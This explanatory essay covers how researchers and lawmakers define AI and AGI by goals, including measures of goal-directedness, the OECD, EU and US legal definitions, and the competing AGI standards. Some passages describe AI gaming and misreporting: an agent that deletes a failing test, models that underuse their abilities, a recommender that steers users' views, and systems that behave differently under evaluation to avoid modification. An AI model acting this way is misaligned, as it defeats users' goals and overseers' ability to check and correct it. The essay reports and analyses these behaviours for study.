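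The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese 70 percent of the time, and choosing left 30 percent. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that is after cheese will change direction once it has had enough trials to notice. It will also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way.

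Further experiments can show which of these things matters to the mouse for its own sake. If the experimenters arranged for the mouse's position to have no effect on whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that its position was only a means to its goal of getting cheese. The method can identify the goal as well as the agent, provided that experimenters can make these changes and the system has some way to learn about them.

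Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still turn the heater on whenever the room was cold, so it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as one. Kenton and colleagues think this wider view is often the relevant one, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The drawback for anyone drafting a definition is that including designers would again cover Scherer's stamping machine, along with nearly every other useful machine, because its designers would also have built something else if stamping had different effects.

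Whether the chess engine passes depends on what counts as informing it. A traditional engine stores the rules of chess and searches through the positions they allow. If officials changed how knights move, it would keep choosing moves that suited the old game until a programmer edited the stored rules. The same search would then choose moves that suited the new game. It seems fair to call this edit informing the engine, since the part that chooses moves stays the same, and in that case the engine passes. Making the simple thermostat adapt would mean reversing its switch, which would be rebuilding the thermostat rather than informing it.

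The test can also reveal goals that designers tried to avoid. A recommendation system rewarded for clicks may push users toward extreme views, because their clicks are then easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues show that this may fail if developers built the model from past users' data. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and so would what the system learns to recommend. By their test, the system still influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

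### Measuring the degree

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number by asking how much better the hypothesis of a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision, it amounts to:

MEG = (average log-probability of the actual choice if the system pursues the goal) − (log-probability of that choice under random guessing)

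If the system makes several decisions, the differences are summed. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to what happened. It is 0 for a certain and correct prediction and becomes more negative as the prediction gets worse. Systems can pursue a goal with more or less skill, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every possible level of success. For each level, they assume the system's behaviour is otherwise as random as possible, and they keep the level that best predicts what the system does.

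Their example is again a mouse with cheese on its left or right, but this time it can see the cheese and there is no ice. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives each direction its true probability, for an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could distinguish this case from a mouse that always went toward the cheese.

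The highest possible MEG score rises with the number of options. For the goal of keeping a room at its set temperature, a thermostat that always switched correctly would score 0.69 per decision, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A chess engine choosing among 30 moves could score up to 3.4. The thermostat's score is low but above zero, so anyone using MEG to define AI would have to pick a minimum score, as they would with Legg and Hutter's measure.

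An observer also has to supply the goal or, when it is unknown, a class of possible goals. In the second case, MacDermott and colleagues search the class for the goal that best predicts the system's behaviour. Enlarging the class can raise the score but cannot lower it, so the result depends partly on which goals the observer considers. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises their definition on conceptual and technical grounds, finds related problems with attempts to locate goals in a model's internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of interacting agents instead.

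### Four things a language model's goal can mean

Suppose a user asks a language model agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests, and the agent deletes the test. Whether the agent pursued its goal depends on which of four things "goal" means.

One candidate for a language model's goal is reducing its training loss. Developers first train the network to predict text, adjusting it to reduce the loss, which rises when the network gave a low probability to the fragment that actually came next. By the reasoning that Kenton and colleagues apply to other trained systems, the agent here is the training process, because different text would have led it to produce a different network, whereas the finished network no longer changes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero on their measure for any goal it cannot affect, and during this stage the network's guesses do not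 affect the text it reads. The training objective of a bare next-word predictor is therefore a poor reason to say that it acts toward a goal in the world.

Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores and changes in ways that make high scores more likely. The objective might be code that passes its tests, or answers that people prefer. In the example, deleting the test could earn a high score if the scoring program only counted failures. This objective again belongs to the training process, and Kenton and colleagues say that a trained system with fixed weights generally fails their test for agency. That conclusion is less clear for language models, because they can read about a change and adapt to it. If a user tells a capable model that two commands have swapped their effects, it will usually swap the commands it gives. People also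 learn about such changes by being told, and Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because they are so easy to inform.

The user's instruction is a goal in the everyday sense. It changes from one conversation to the next, and the agent in the example failed to follow it.

Finally, an agent's goal can mean the goal that best explains what it did. "Make the test failures disappear" explains the deleted test much better than "repair the program" does. This goal might match the instruction, the objective used in training or neither, and one episode is rarely enough to tell. This sense of "goal" matters most for predicting what the agent will do next.

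### How fully models use their abilities

The instruction is the easiest of the four to study, because experimenters write it themselves. Even so, a model might fail to carry it out through inability or through lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with this score:

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

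Suppose that stacking two blocks at random gives towers averaging 15 cm. A model can measure blocks well enough to average 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm. It achieves 1 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over random stacking, so its score is 0.5. A less capable model that makes full use of its ability scores 1.

Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 percent. In the first task, they had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. In the second, they were told the heights and had to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, they also had to build the two towers, while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from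 Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. The last task combined all of this, but the models were not told the heights.

The researchers separately tested each model's component skills, such as estimating the height of a single block. They then simulated how well the model would perform if it used those skills fully in the larger task. Each model attempted every task and component 30 times for each number of blocks.

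Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, a difference far smaller than the typical error of about 1 cm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

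The score differed from plain success. No model did the third task perfectly, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they built as well as they could. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building when that was all they had to do, but no better than the others in the full task, so they scored lower. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still far worse than it could build. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

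Calling this a lack of effort assumes the models understood how the steps fitted together, and the researchers' reading of the logs suggests they nearly always did. Longer conversations might have degraded the models' performance, but when the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves. It is harder to rule out that developers trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, a possibility Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Such training works against repeated measurement, so a low score for the user's goal could reflect a different goal learned in training. The experiment also used a single toy setting and models from early 2025 or before, leaving out the reasoning models of the time because they kept inventing the environment's replies. Its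 scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, but the method still applies to them.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as a system becomes more capable, its success at a task becomes weaker evidence of its objectives. A system with the wrong objective may be helpful because that serves the objective, and may behave differently under evaluation to avoid being modified. The study therefore examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour, and describes this as a first step.

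### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Someone has to make choices before any of these tests can give a result. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common account of agency, in which a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its circumstances in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking any of these four conditions requires a prior commitment that the system itself does not determine, and they call the set of commitments a reference frame.

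The boundary of a person using a stick may or may not include the stick. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer puts into a causal model, as Kenton and colleagues had already noted about their own test. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A program that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if it only has to vary its output with its input, but not if its rule has to change.

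The most serious difficulty is that any behaviour can be explained by some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees behaves exactly as if its goal were to output 20 degrees, and a rock on a slope behaves as if its goal were to roll down. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Observers need some extra principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to rule these explanations out.

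Abel and colleagues overstate what they show when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and the question of how to choose a frame to later work. They also suggest that predictive power could guide the choice, which would bring back Dennett's point that whether a stance succeeds is not up to us, even though adopting it is optional. Rules can also be firm when they depend on a frame. Speed depends on a frame of reference, but police can enforce a speed limit because everyone agrees to measure speed relative to the road.

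A definition of AI as a system that acts toward goals needs a similar agreement. Without one, a person who looks only at a language model and another who includes its harness could disagree about whether the system has a goal, without either being mistaken. Drafters can state where the system ends, whether its designers' aims count, and which of the four kinds of goal they mean. The OECD's reference to explicit and implicit objectives settles part of this. The right choice depends on the rule. In a law on who pays for damage, drafters have good reason to consider the designers' aims. In a law on machines that might escape human control, they need to consider what the finished system will do when its circumstances change.

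## How laws define AI by its objectives

The goal-based definition entered law mainly through the OECD, whose member countries began discussing the subject in 2018. They chose to define an "AI system" instead of "AI", because a system is more tangible and easier to make policy about. In November 2023 they approved a revision of their 2019 definition, and the OECD (2024) published a memorandum explaining it. They wrote the definition for a set of recommendations to governments, but the European Union based the definition in its AI Act, a binding law, on the 2023 wording, and the United States Congress had already put most of the 2019 wording into a statute. These texts use "objective" where AI researchers usually write "goal".

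### The OECD's two versions

An OECD blog post, *What Is AI?* (not the textbook section of the same name), marks every change between the two versions.

| Part of the definition | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | "make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" |
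| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | the same three and "content", after the words "such as" |
| Effects | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Independence | "varying levels of autonomy" | varying "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

Adding "content" extended the definition to generated text and pictures, and "such as" allows for kinds of output that nobody has thought of yet. "Can influence" covers a system whose advice people are free to ignore.

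The removal of "human-defined" is the most important change for a definition based on goals. The OECD still holds that a system's objectives always trace to a human who started its development, but it also recognises that some systems develop their own sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems. Under the 2019 wording, a developer could have argued that such a system fell outside the definition. Krafft and colleagues had recommended the 2019 text partly because it made clear that an AI system's goals are human goals. The revised definition covers more systems but loses that emphasis.

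The memorandum describes four kinds of objective, which can overlap:

- **Explicit and human-defined.** The developer writes the objective into the system, for example as a formula to maximise. Simple classifiers, which sort items into categories, and game-playing programs have objectives of this kind.
- **Implicit in rules.** A driving system might have the rule that it must stop if the traffic light is red. Its designer wants it to obey the law and avoid accidents, but neither aim appears anywhere in the system.
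- **Implicit in training data.** A large language model learns to imitate human language from examples. Its engineers may not know which objectives the examples contain.
- **Not fully known in advance.** A recommender system may gradually work out what a user prefers from the user's reactions.

This list mostly concerns how an objective gets into a system. It leaves out a user's request to a language model because the OECD treats a prompt as an input. Under the list, even simple machines can have objectives. A thermostat's rule serves the aim of a warm room just as the red-light rule serves safe driving, and the same reasoning would cover Scherer's stamping machine. Once the OECD accepted implicit objectives, some other part of the definition had to separate AI from ordinary machinery.

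### The European definition

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 with a definition of AI close to the OECD's first version. It covered software that pursued "human-defined objectives" and used a technique from an attached list. The list included machine learning but also general statistical and optimisation methods, and critics objected that the definition would cover many conventional programs. The negotiators removed the list and adopted the OECD's new wording almost unchanged. The final text, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, moves autonomy into the main clause and adds that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

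The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. The system must be machine-based, but all software runs on a machine. Autonomy requires only "some degree of independence" from human involvement, and a program that turns typed inputs into an output by itself has enough. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, objects that most computer programs run automatically once written. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may". The output must be able to influence something, and nearly every useful program produces such an output.

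The element on objectives is just as permissive. The Commission says observers can deduce implicit objectives from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. But any behaviour fits some objective, as Abel and colleagues argued about goals in general.

The Commission also separates a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. The objective of a company's virtual assistant may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions only objectives, though other parts of the Act depend heavily on intended purpose.

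The remaining element of the definition is inference. An explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, calls the capability to infer a "key characteristic" of AI systems and excludes systems that merely carry out rules "defined solely by natural persons". The Commission's guidelines call inference indispensable. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) presents a questionnaire that helps companies classify their own systems. Its question about the definition names three conditions, none of which is having an objective: generating outputs from data, deciding with some autonomy, and inferring responses.

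### What "infers" leaves out

In machine learning, inference usually means running a finished model on new data. The Act uses the word more broadly, to include building the system. A spam filter infers how to generate its outputs by learning from labelled emails which patterns indicate spam. Systems can also infer from knowledge encoded by people. Early medical expert systems, for example, combined doctors' rules to reach a diagnosis.

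The Commission approved a draft of its guidelines on 6 February 2025 and issued the final version that July. They don't bind anyone, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They place four groups of systems outside the definition:

- **Aids to mathematical optimisation.** These include a model that speeds up a weather simulation by approximating the physics of clouds, and one that helps a satellite network allocate bandwidth.
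- **Basic data processing.** Examples are database searches, ordinary spreadsheets and charts of a company's sales.
- **Classical heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding approximate solutions.** The Commission's example is a chess program that searches ahead, assumes the opponent will reply as well as possible, and scores positions with a formula that people wrote.
- **Simple predictions.** A program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average is one example.

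Some of the Commission's reasons for excluding systems are weak. It suggests that long-established use may indicate that a method is only basic data processing, and it excludes simple prediction systems because of their "performance", even though they may technically use machine learning. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties replies in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the age of a technique should be irrelevant. Dropping methods from the definition as they become familiar would repeat a pattern McCarthy complained of, in which people stop calling something AI as soon as it works.

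The treatment of chess is also hard to defend, because the Commission elsewhere lists search methods among the techniques that enable inference. The OECD's post discusses Deep Blue as an example of symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit descriptions. The rules Deep Blue's engineers gave it were enough for making legal moves, but its good moves came mostly from reasoning about how the game might continue. On that account, a search-based chess engine infers as much as an expert system does. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious logic behind the examples on either side of the line. Excluding chess engines does little practical harm, because they pose little risk to people, but it leaves one of the clearest examples of a machine pursuing an objective outside a definition that mentions objectives.

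### Two nearly identical credit scorecards

The boundary matters more in lending, because the AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, which can bring extensive duties. Lenders often use logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each fact about an applicant a weight and converts the total into a probability. The guidelines mention logistic regression in the passage on optimisation, and readers disagree about whether this excludes all systems that use it from the Act's definition of AI.

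Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, sort systems into five levels according to how much the data shape them:

| Level | Role of the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; people write the whole rule | A fixed formula |
| 1 | Set the numbers in a formula whose form people chose | Logistic regression |
| 2 | Select among options that people listed | Automatic choice of which facts to use |
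| 3 | Build the structure of the rule | A decision tree |
| 4 | Also determine how the system represents its inputs | A neural network |

They conclude that level 0 is outside the Act's definition and that levels 3 and 4 have the capability to infer. The status of levels 1 and 2 is unclear.

To show why this matters, the researchers built two scorecards from the same records of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard adds or subtracts points for facts such as income and late payments. For the first, an algorithm divided each fact into bands and chose which facts to include. For the second, the researchers did both by hand, with the help of statistics. They used logistic regression to produce the final points for both. The first scorecard reaches level 3 because an algorithm built its bands, while the second stays at level 1.

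The scorecards performed almost equally well. They achieved 0.852 and 0.850 on a common measure of how well a score separates people who default from people who don't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first scorecard had eight bands for income and the second had five, plus one for missing values. Both used the same bands for payments 30 to 59 days late. They gave 8 points to a borrower with no such payments, and took away 13 and 14 points for one late payment and 28 and 29 for two or more.

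On one reading of the guidelines, only the first scorecard is an AI system. Two applicants with the same history could then receive almost the same score from two lenders, but the Act would protect only one of them. Poretschkin and Naeven also find that the first scorecard would lose its capability to infer if an expert replaced all the algorithm's bands with new ones. A lender might therefore be able to leave the Act's scope by having its staff do more of the work, without making the result any fairer.

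On another reading, fitting the weights to data is already inference, so both scorecards count as AI. ICCL argues that the guidelines exclude regression only when it serves to improve optimisation, and that a system using regression to make decisions about people is covered. This reading fits the Act's aims better. Lawmakers listed credit scoring because a bad score can harm someone, and it can do so whether a person or an algorithm chose the income bands.

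### The American definition

The U.S. definition, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) in the chapter on the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, still refers to "human-defined objectives" in the official text of August 2025. Congress enacted it on 1 January 2021, before the OECD revised its own definition. The U.S. definition lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs, but not content.

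These differences matter less than they seem to. Humans define a language model's objectives both in training, when developers choose next-word prediction, and in use, when users give it tasks. The statutory definition depends on what a system *can* do for human-defined objectives. An agent that can repair programs on request meets that condition, even if it sometimes deletes a failing test instead and may then be pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. The missing word "content" is also a small obstacle, because generated text is technically a series of predictions, as the European Commission acknowledges.

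The statute also has a version of the inference test. A second sentence describes AI systems as perceiving environments, turning what they perceive into models through automated analysis, and using "model inference" to formulate options. A thermostat fits the first sentence because it makes decisions for a human-defined objective, but it does not fit the second because it builds no model.

The chapter containing this definition mostly organises research, through bodies such as an advisory committee and a network of research institutes. An overly broad definition does little harm there, because it doesn't impose safety duties on anyone who builds a borderline system. But other policies use the same definition, including an executive order on American leadership in AI that is included in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

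Congress had used a very different definition in its defence act for the 2019 financial year, which Schuett traces largely to Russell and Norvig's textbook. The definition lists five alternatives. One covers systems that achieve goals through perception, planning and action, and another covers systems designed to think or act like a human. Because a system needs to meet only one alternative, the definition is unlikely to leave anything out, but two systems can both count as AI while having nothing in common.

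### The seven cases under European law

Applying the EU definition to the seven test cases, with the Commission's guidelines as the interpretation, gives these results:

| Case | Objective | Does it infer how to generate outputs? | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Implicit in its rule | No, it carries out a rule that people wrote | No |
| Chess engine | Explicit: to win | Yes if it learned from data; disputed if it only searches | Only if it learned |
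| Licence-plate reader | Explicit: to read plates correctly | Yes, if it learned from labelled images | Yes |
| Robot vacuum | Explicit or implicit in its rules | Depends on how it navigates | Depends |
| Bare next-word predictor | Explicit in training, with others implicit in the data | Yes | Yes, as part of a system |
| Language model agent | The same, along with any that further training added | Yes | Yes |
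| Human adult | Many | Yes | No, not a machine |

Every case has an objective, so having one doesn't distinguish any of them. The human adult fails only because the definition requires a machine. The Commission interprets "machine" broadly enough to include biological systems that provide computing capacity, presumably meaning cells grown for that purpose and not people.

Language models show how far the legal term "objective" has moved from the idea of acting toward a goal. The Commission gives models that learn to predict the next fragment of text as an example of AI, but being trained to predict text is a poor reason to say that a model pursues anything in the world. Strictly, the network alone is a model, not a system, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

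The licence-plate reader only reports, but Krafft and colleagues count its output as a recommendation that influences how police deal with their surroundings. Whether the robot vacuum counts as AI depends on how it works, which a buyer might not be able to tell. A vacuum that turns whenever it hits a wall follows rules that people wrote, while one that learned to recognise furniture from images has the capability to infer.

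### How researchers and policymakers defined AI in 2019

AI researchers were also divided over the robot vacuum. In their surveys of May and July 2019, Krafft and colleagues asked what researchers called AI, and then compared the answers with definitions in policy documents. Their first survey, of 98 researchers, showed pictures and descriptions of six technologies. These percentages agreed at least somewhat that each was AI:

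| Technology | Agreed that it was AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Licence-plate reader | 80% |
| Software that compares faces with police booking photos | 74% |
| Roomba | 60% |
| Infrared camera | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

Eighteen of these researchers also wrote their own definitions. Krafft and colleagues sorted these definitions with Russell and Norvig's scheme and found that 72 percent used an ideal standard, such as accomplishing a specified task, instead of a human one. The second survey asked 86 researchers to choose the best of four sample definitions. Sixty-five percent picked one with an ideal standard, and 66 percent said that an ideal standard was the most important characteristic of AI.

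Krafft and colleagues examined 40 English-language policy documents that governments, companies and other organizations published between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen of them, or 38 percent, made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions they found, 57 percent compared AI with human thought or behaviour. The word "human" appeared in 62 percent of the policy definitions but only 28 percent of the researchers' definitions.

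Krafft and colleagues worried that comparing AI to humans would shift lawmakers' attention from existing machines to hypothetical ones. The researchers in their first survey were more concerned about present harms, with more than 80 percent agreeing that economic inequality and discrimination were relevant issues for AI and 42 percent saying the same of a threat to humanity's existence. Human comparisons are less tied to distant technology now that widely used language models converse, write and program.

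These are small samples of volunteers, mostly from mailing lists. The 72 percent figure comes from eighteen definitions, and the two people classifying them initially agreed on the category only 56 percent of the time. The 57 percent figure comes from about 25 definitions, and many of the documents were statements of ethical principles, not laws. But the samples roughly matched the field's estimated demographics, and the team repeated both surveys with 108 and 44 researchers recruited through personal networks and social media. The results are best read as a record of opinion in 2019. The researchers' preference has since become policy in the OECD, EU and current US definitions of an AI system, none of which compares a system with human beings.

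### Narrowing the definition or replacing it

Schuett's complaint about over-inclusion applies to all three definitions, because many systems that generate outputs for an objective need no regulation. The OECD replies that its definition is deliberately broad and that users may need to add criteria for a particular context. It also points out that a simple system can still carry risks, although its safety may be easier to check.

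The EU follows this advice. It bans some uses, imposes strict duties on high-risk ones and requires transparency for a few others. The Commission says the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the AI Act. Lawmakers can adjust these categories without changing the definition of AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments in July 2026 narrowed the term "safety component", so that an AI system serves a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety.

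Linklaters concludes that the vague definition may not matter much in practice, because the most heavily regulated uses usually need sophisticated technology that is clearly AI, and for other uses it makes little practical difference whether a system counts as AI. Credit scoring is a serious exception. It is a high-risk use, and a simple method works well for it. If the definition excludes a scorecard, extra criteria can't bring it back into scope, because they only remove systems that a broad definition wrongly includes.

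Schuett would go further and stop using the term "AI" to set a law's scope. Lawmakers would instead start from the risk they want to reduce and name its main causes, which could be a technique, an application or a capability. For example, a law could apply to facial recognition for law enforcement that uses supervised learning, meaning learning from labelled examples. Schuett recommends such combinations because a law based on only one kind of cause would cover too much. A law on reinforcement learning would include systems that play games, and a law on machines that can move physical objects would include vending machines as well as industrial robots.

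One objection is that courts interpret vague terms all the time and could do the same with "AI". Schuett answers that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is close to the extreme. Leaving the details to judges would also only change who has to solve the problem. Schuett considered the EU's 2021 draft a partial example of the risk-based approach, and called its definition of AI an "empty shell" because the lists of techniques and high-risk applications determined what the law covered. That description doesn't fit the final Act, which kept the list of applications but replaced the list of techniques with the capability to infer. A credit scorecard's legal status can therefore now depend on the definition.

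Laws that name techniques can also miss simple systems that do harm. Schuett suggested that a recruiting system based on simple statistics would not pose the same risks as one based on supervised learning. But O'Shaughnessy argues that lawmakers should start with a broad scope, because people may overlook the harm simple algorithms do when the mathematics makes them look objective. The two scorecards support O'Shaughnessy, at least for laws about fair treatment. A law that named only the application would cover both scorecards, but adding a technique could again exclude one.

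Schuett concedes that a list of applications can become outdated, since new uses will almost certainly appear. O'Shaughnessy proposes that legislators pass a broad definition and let agencies write precise rules, which they can update more quickly. Neither approach works as easily for a system with no particular application, so Schuett would rely more on capabilities for AGI. Because generality itself seems too vague to define in law, Schuett suggests naming a more specific ability that could lead to AGI, such as a system's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly.

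## The choices inside a definition of AGI

Schuett considered generality too vague for a law to define. The researchers who made "artificial general intelligence" popular had doubts about the word too, but they wanted a name for an ambition that most of their colleagues had abandoned. The name could serve that purpose without an exact boundary, but predicting when AGI will arrive, or judging whether it already has, requires one.

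### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland warned that self-replicating machines and advanced AI could each automate weapons production, pushing rival states to start building up their arsenals before the other side did. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and are usable in almost any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The systems had to be able to replace people at tasks such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or modelled on the brain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues,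 2026) quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look broader than it was.

The people who spread the term "AGI" had not read Gubrud. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on building powerful AI with broad abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which they knew would annoy people working on other kinds of AI. Goertzel asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but the editors disliked that term because it implied that existing systems such as Deep Blue were weak, and because the philosopher John Searle had used it for a claim about whether machines have minds.

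The new name was a protest against narrow AI, which then dominated the field. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that in the 1990s people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines. He and a colleague held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and an annual conference began in 2008. He told Muehlhauser, in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that he learned at the workshop that many researchers had AGI projects but kept quiet about them for fear of damaging their reputations.

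Goertzel and Pennachin's book, as quoted by Burnell and colleagues, defines AGI as systems with some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. This definition does not mention human beings. Legg and Goertzel made the comparison with people standard by popularising another description of AGI, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that this description leaves open which tasks and which people it refers to.

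### Which humans and which tasks

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. They would judge its English writing, for example, only against people who are fluent and literate in English. When few people have a skill, this sets a much higher standard than comparing the system with all adults would. If one adult in a hundred can read Latin, the median adult cannot read it at all, but a system as good as the median Latin reader is better at Latin than 99.5 percent of adults.

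*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mixes these two standards. It defines AGI as "median human-level" on most cognitive tasks and equates this with the DeepMind level, which is based on skilled adults, but it also describes "median human-level" as the median performance of today's humans.

Other definitions compare AI with different groups of people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, because many practical abilities develop fully only in adulthood and with formal education. In its overview *AGI*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, requires expert-level performance, including on complex projects that take months. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, defends a comparison with skilled people by arguing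 that employers don't hire people at random for most jobs.

The chosen group also has to be fixed in time. Genewein and colleagues note that people become more capable as their technology improves, so a human standard keeps moving. At the extreme, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare superintelligence with groups of tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years using the technology of 2010. Ordinary tests have the same problem, since a mathematician with good software can do far more than one with a pencil. Morris and colleagues would decide case by case whether people may use tools. For example, they would compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

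Writers also disagree about whether AGI must be able to do physical tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which would require a robot body. Morris and colleagues hold that physical abilities make a system more general but are not necessary for AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Much paid work is physical, so a literal reading would seem to require robots, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

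One advantage of paid work as a standard is that economists already measure it. The standard gives little weight to abilities without a clear price, such as comforting a friend, except where they help someone do a job. Hendrycks and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach, testing basic cognitive abilities and leaving out specialised professional knowledge. A system could therefore meet their definition without being able to prepare a company's accounts.

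Definitions also vary in how many tasks they require. "Most" could mean anything over half, while Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, requires AI to be at least as good as humans at "nearly all" the cognitive things humans do. Morris and colleagues use "most" in their definition and decline to give a number. When they discuss testing, they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%, because individual people can't do everything either.

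A number would not help much without an agreed list of tasks. If a system reaches the human level on 80 of 100 tasks, its developer can raise the score from 80 to 95 percent by removing 16 of the tasks it failed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises performance-based definitions because the party claiming to have built AGI often picks the tasks and can add or remove some afterwards. Morris and colleagues propose a benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. It would be easier to show that a system is not AGI than that it is, because testers would only need to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot.

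### Learning, autonomy, cost and combinations

A system can be competent because it already has many skills or because it learns new ones quickly. A machine that can do ten thousand tasks but can never learn another would score higher on a test of existing skills than a machine that starts with none and needs a week to learn each. The second machine would rank higher under Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation, and under Goertzel and Pennachin's requirement that a system learn to solve new problems. Morris and colleagues include learning among the abilities a general system must have, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use, but they do not specify how fast it must learn.

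Some researchers care a great deal about how efficiently a system learns. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than a human after reading far less. ARC Prize, a competition that François Chollet co-founded, defines AGI by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. But a buyer who only wants a translation has no reason to care how much the translator had to read. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, lists human-like learning efficiency among the criteria still in dispute.

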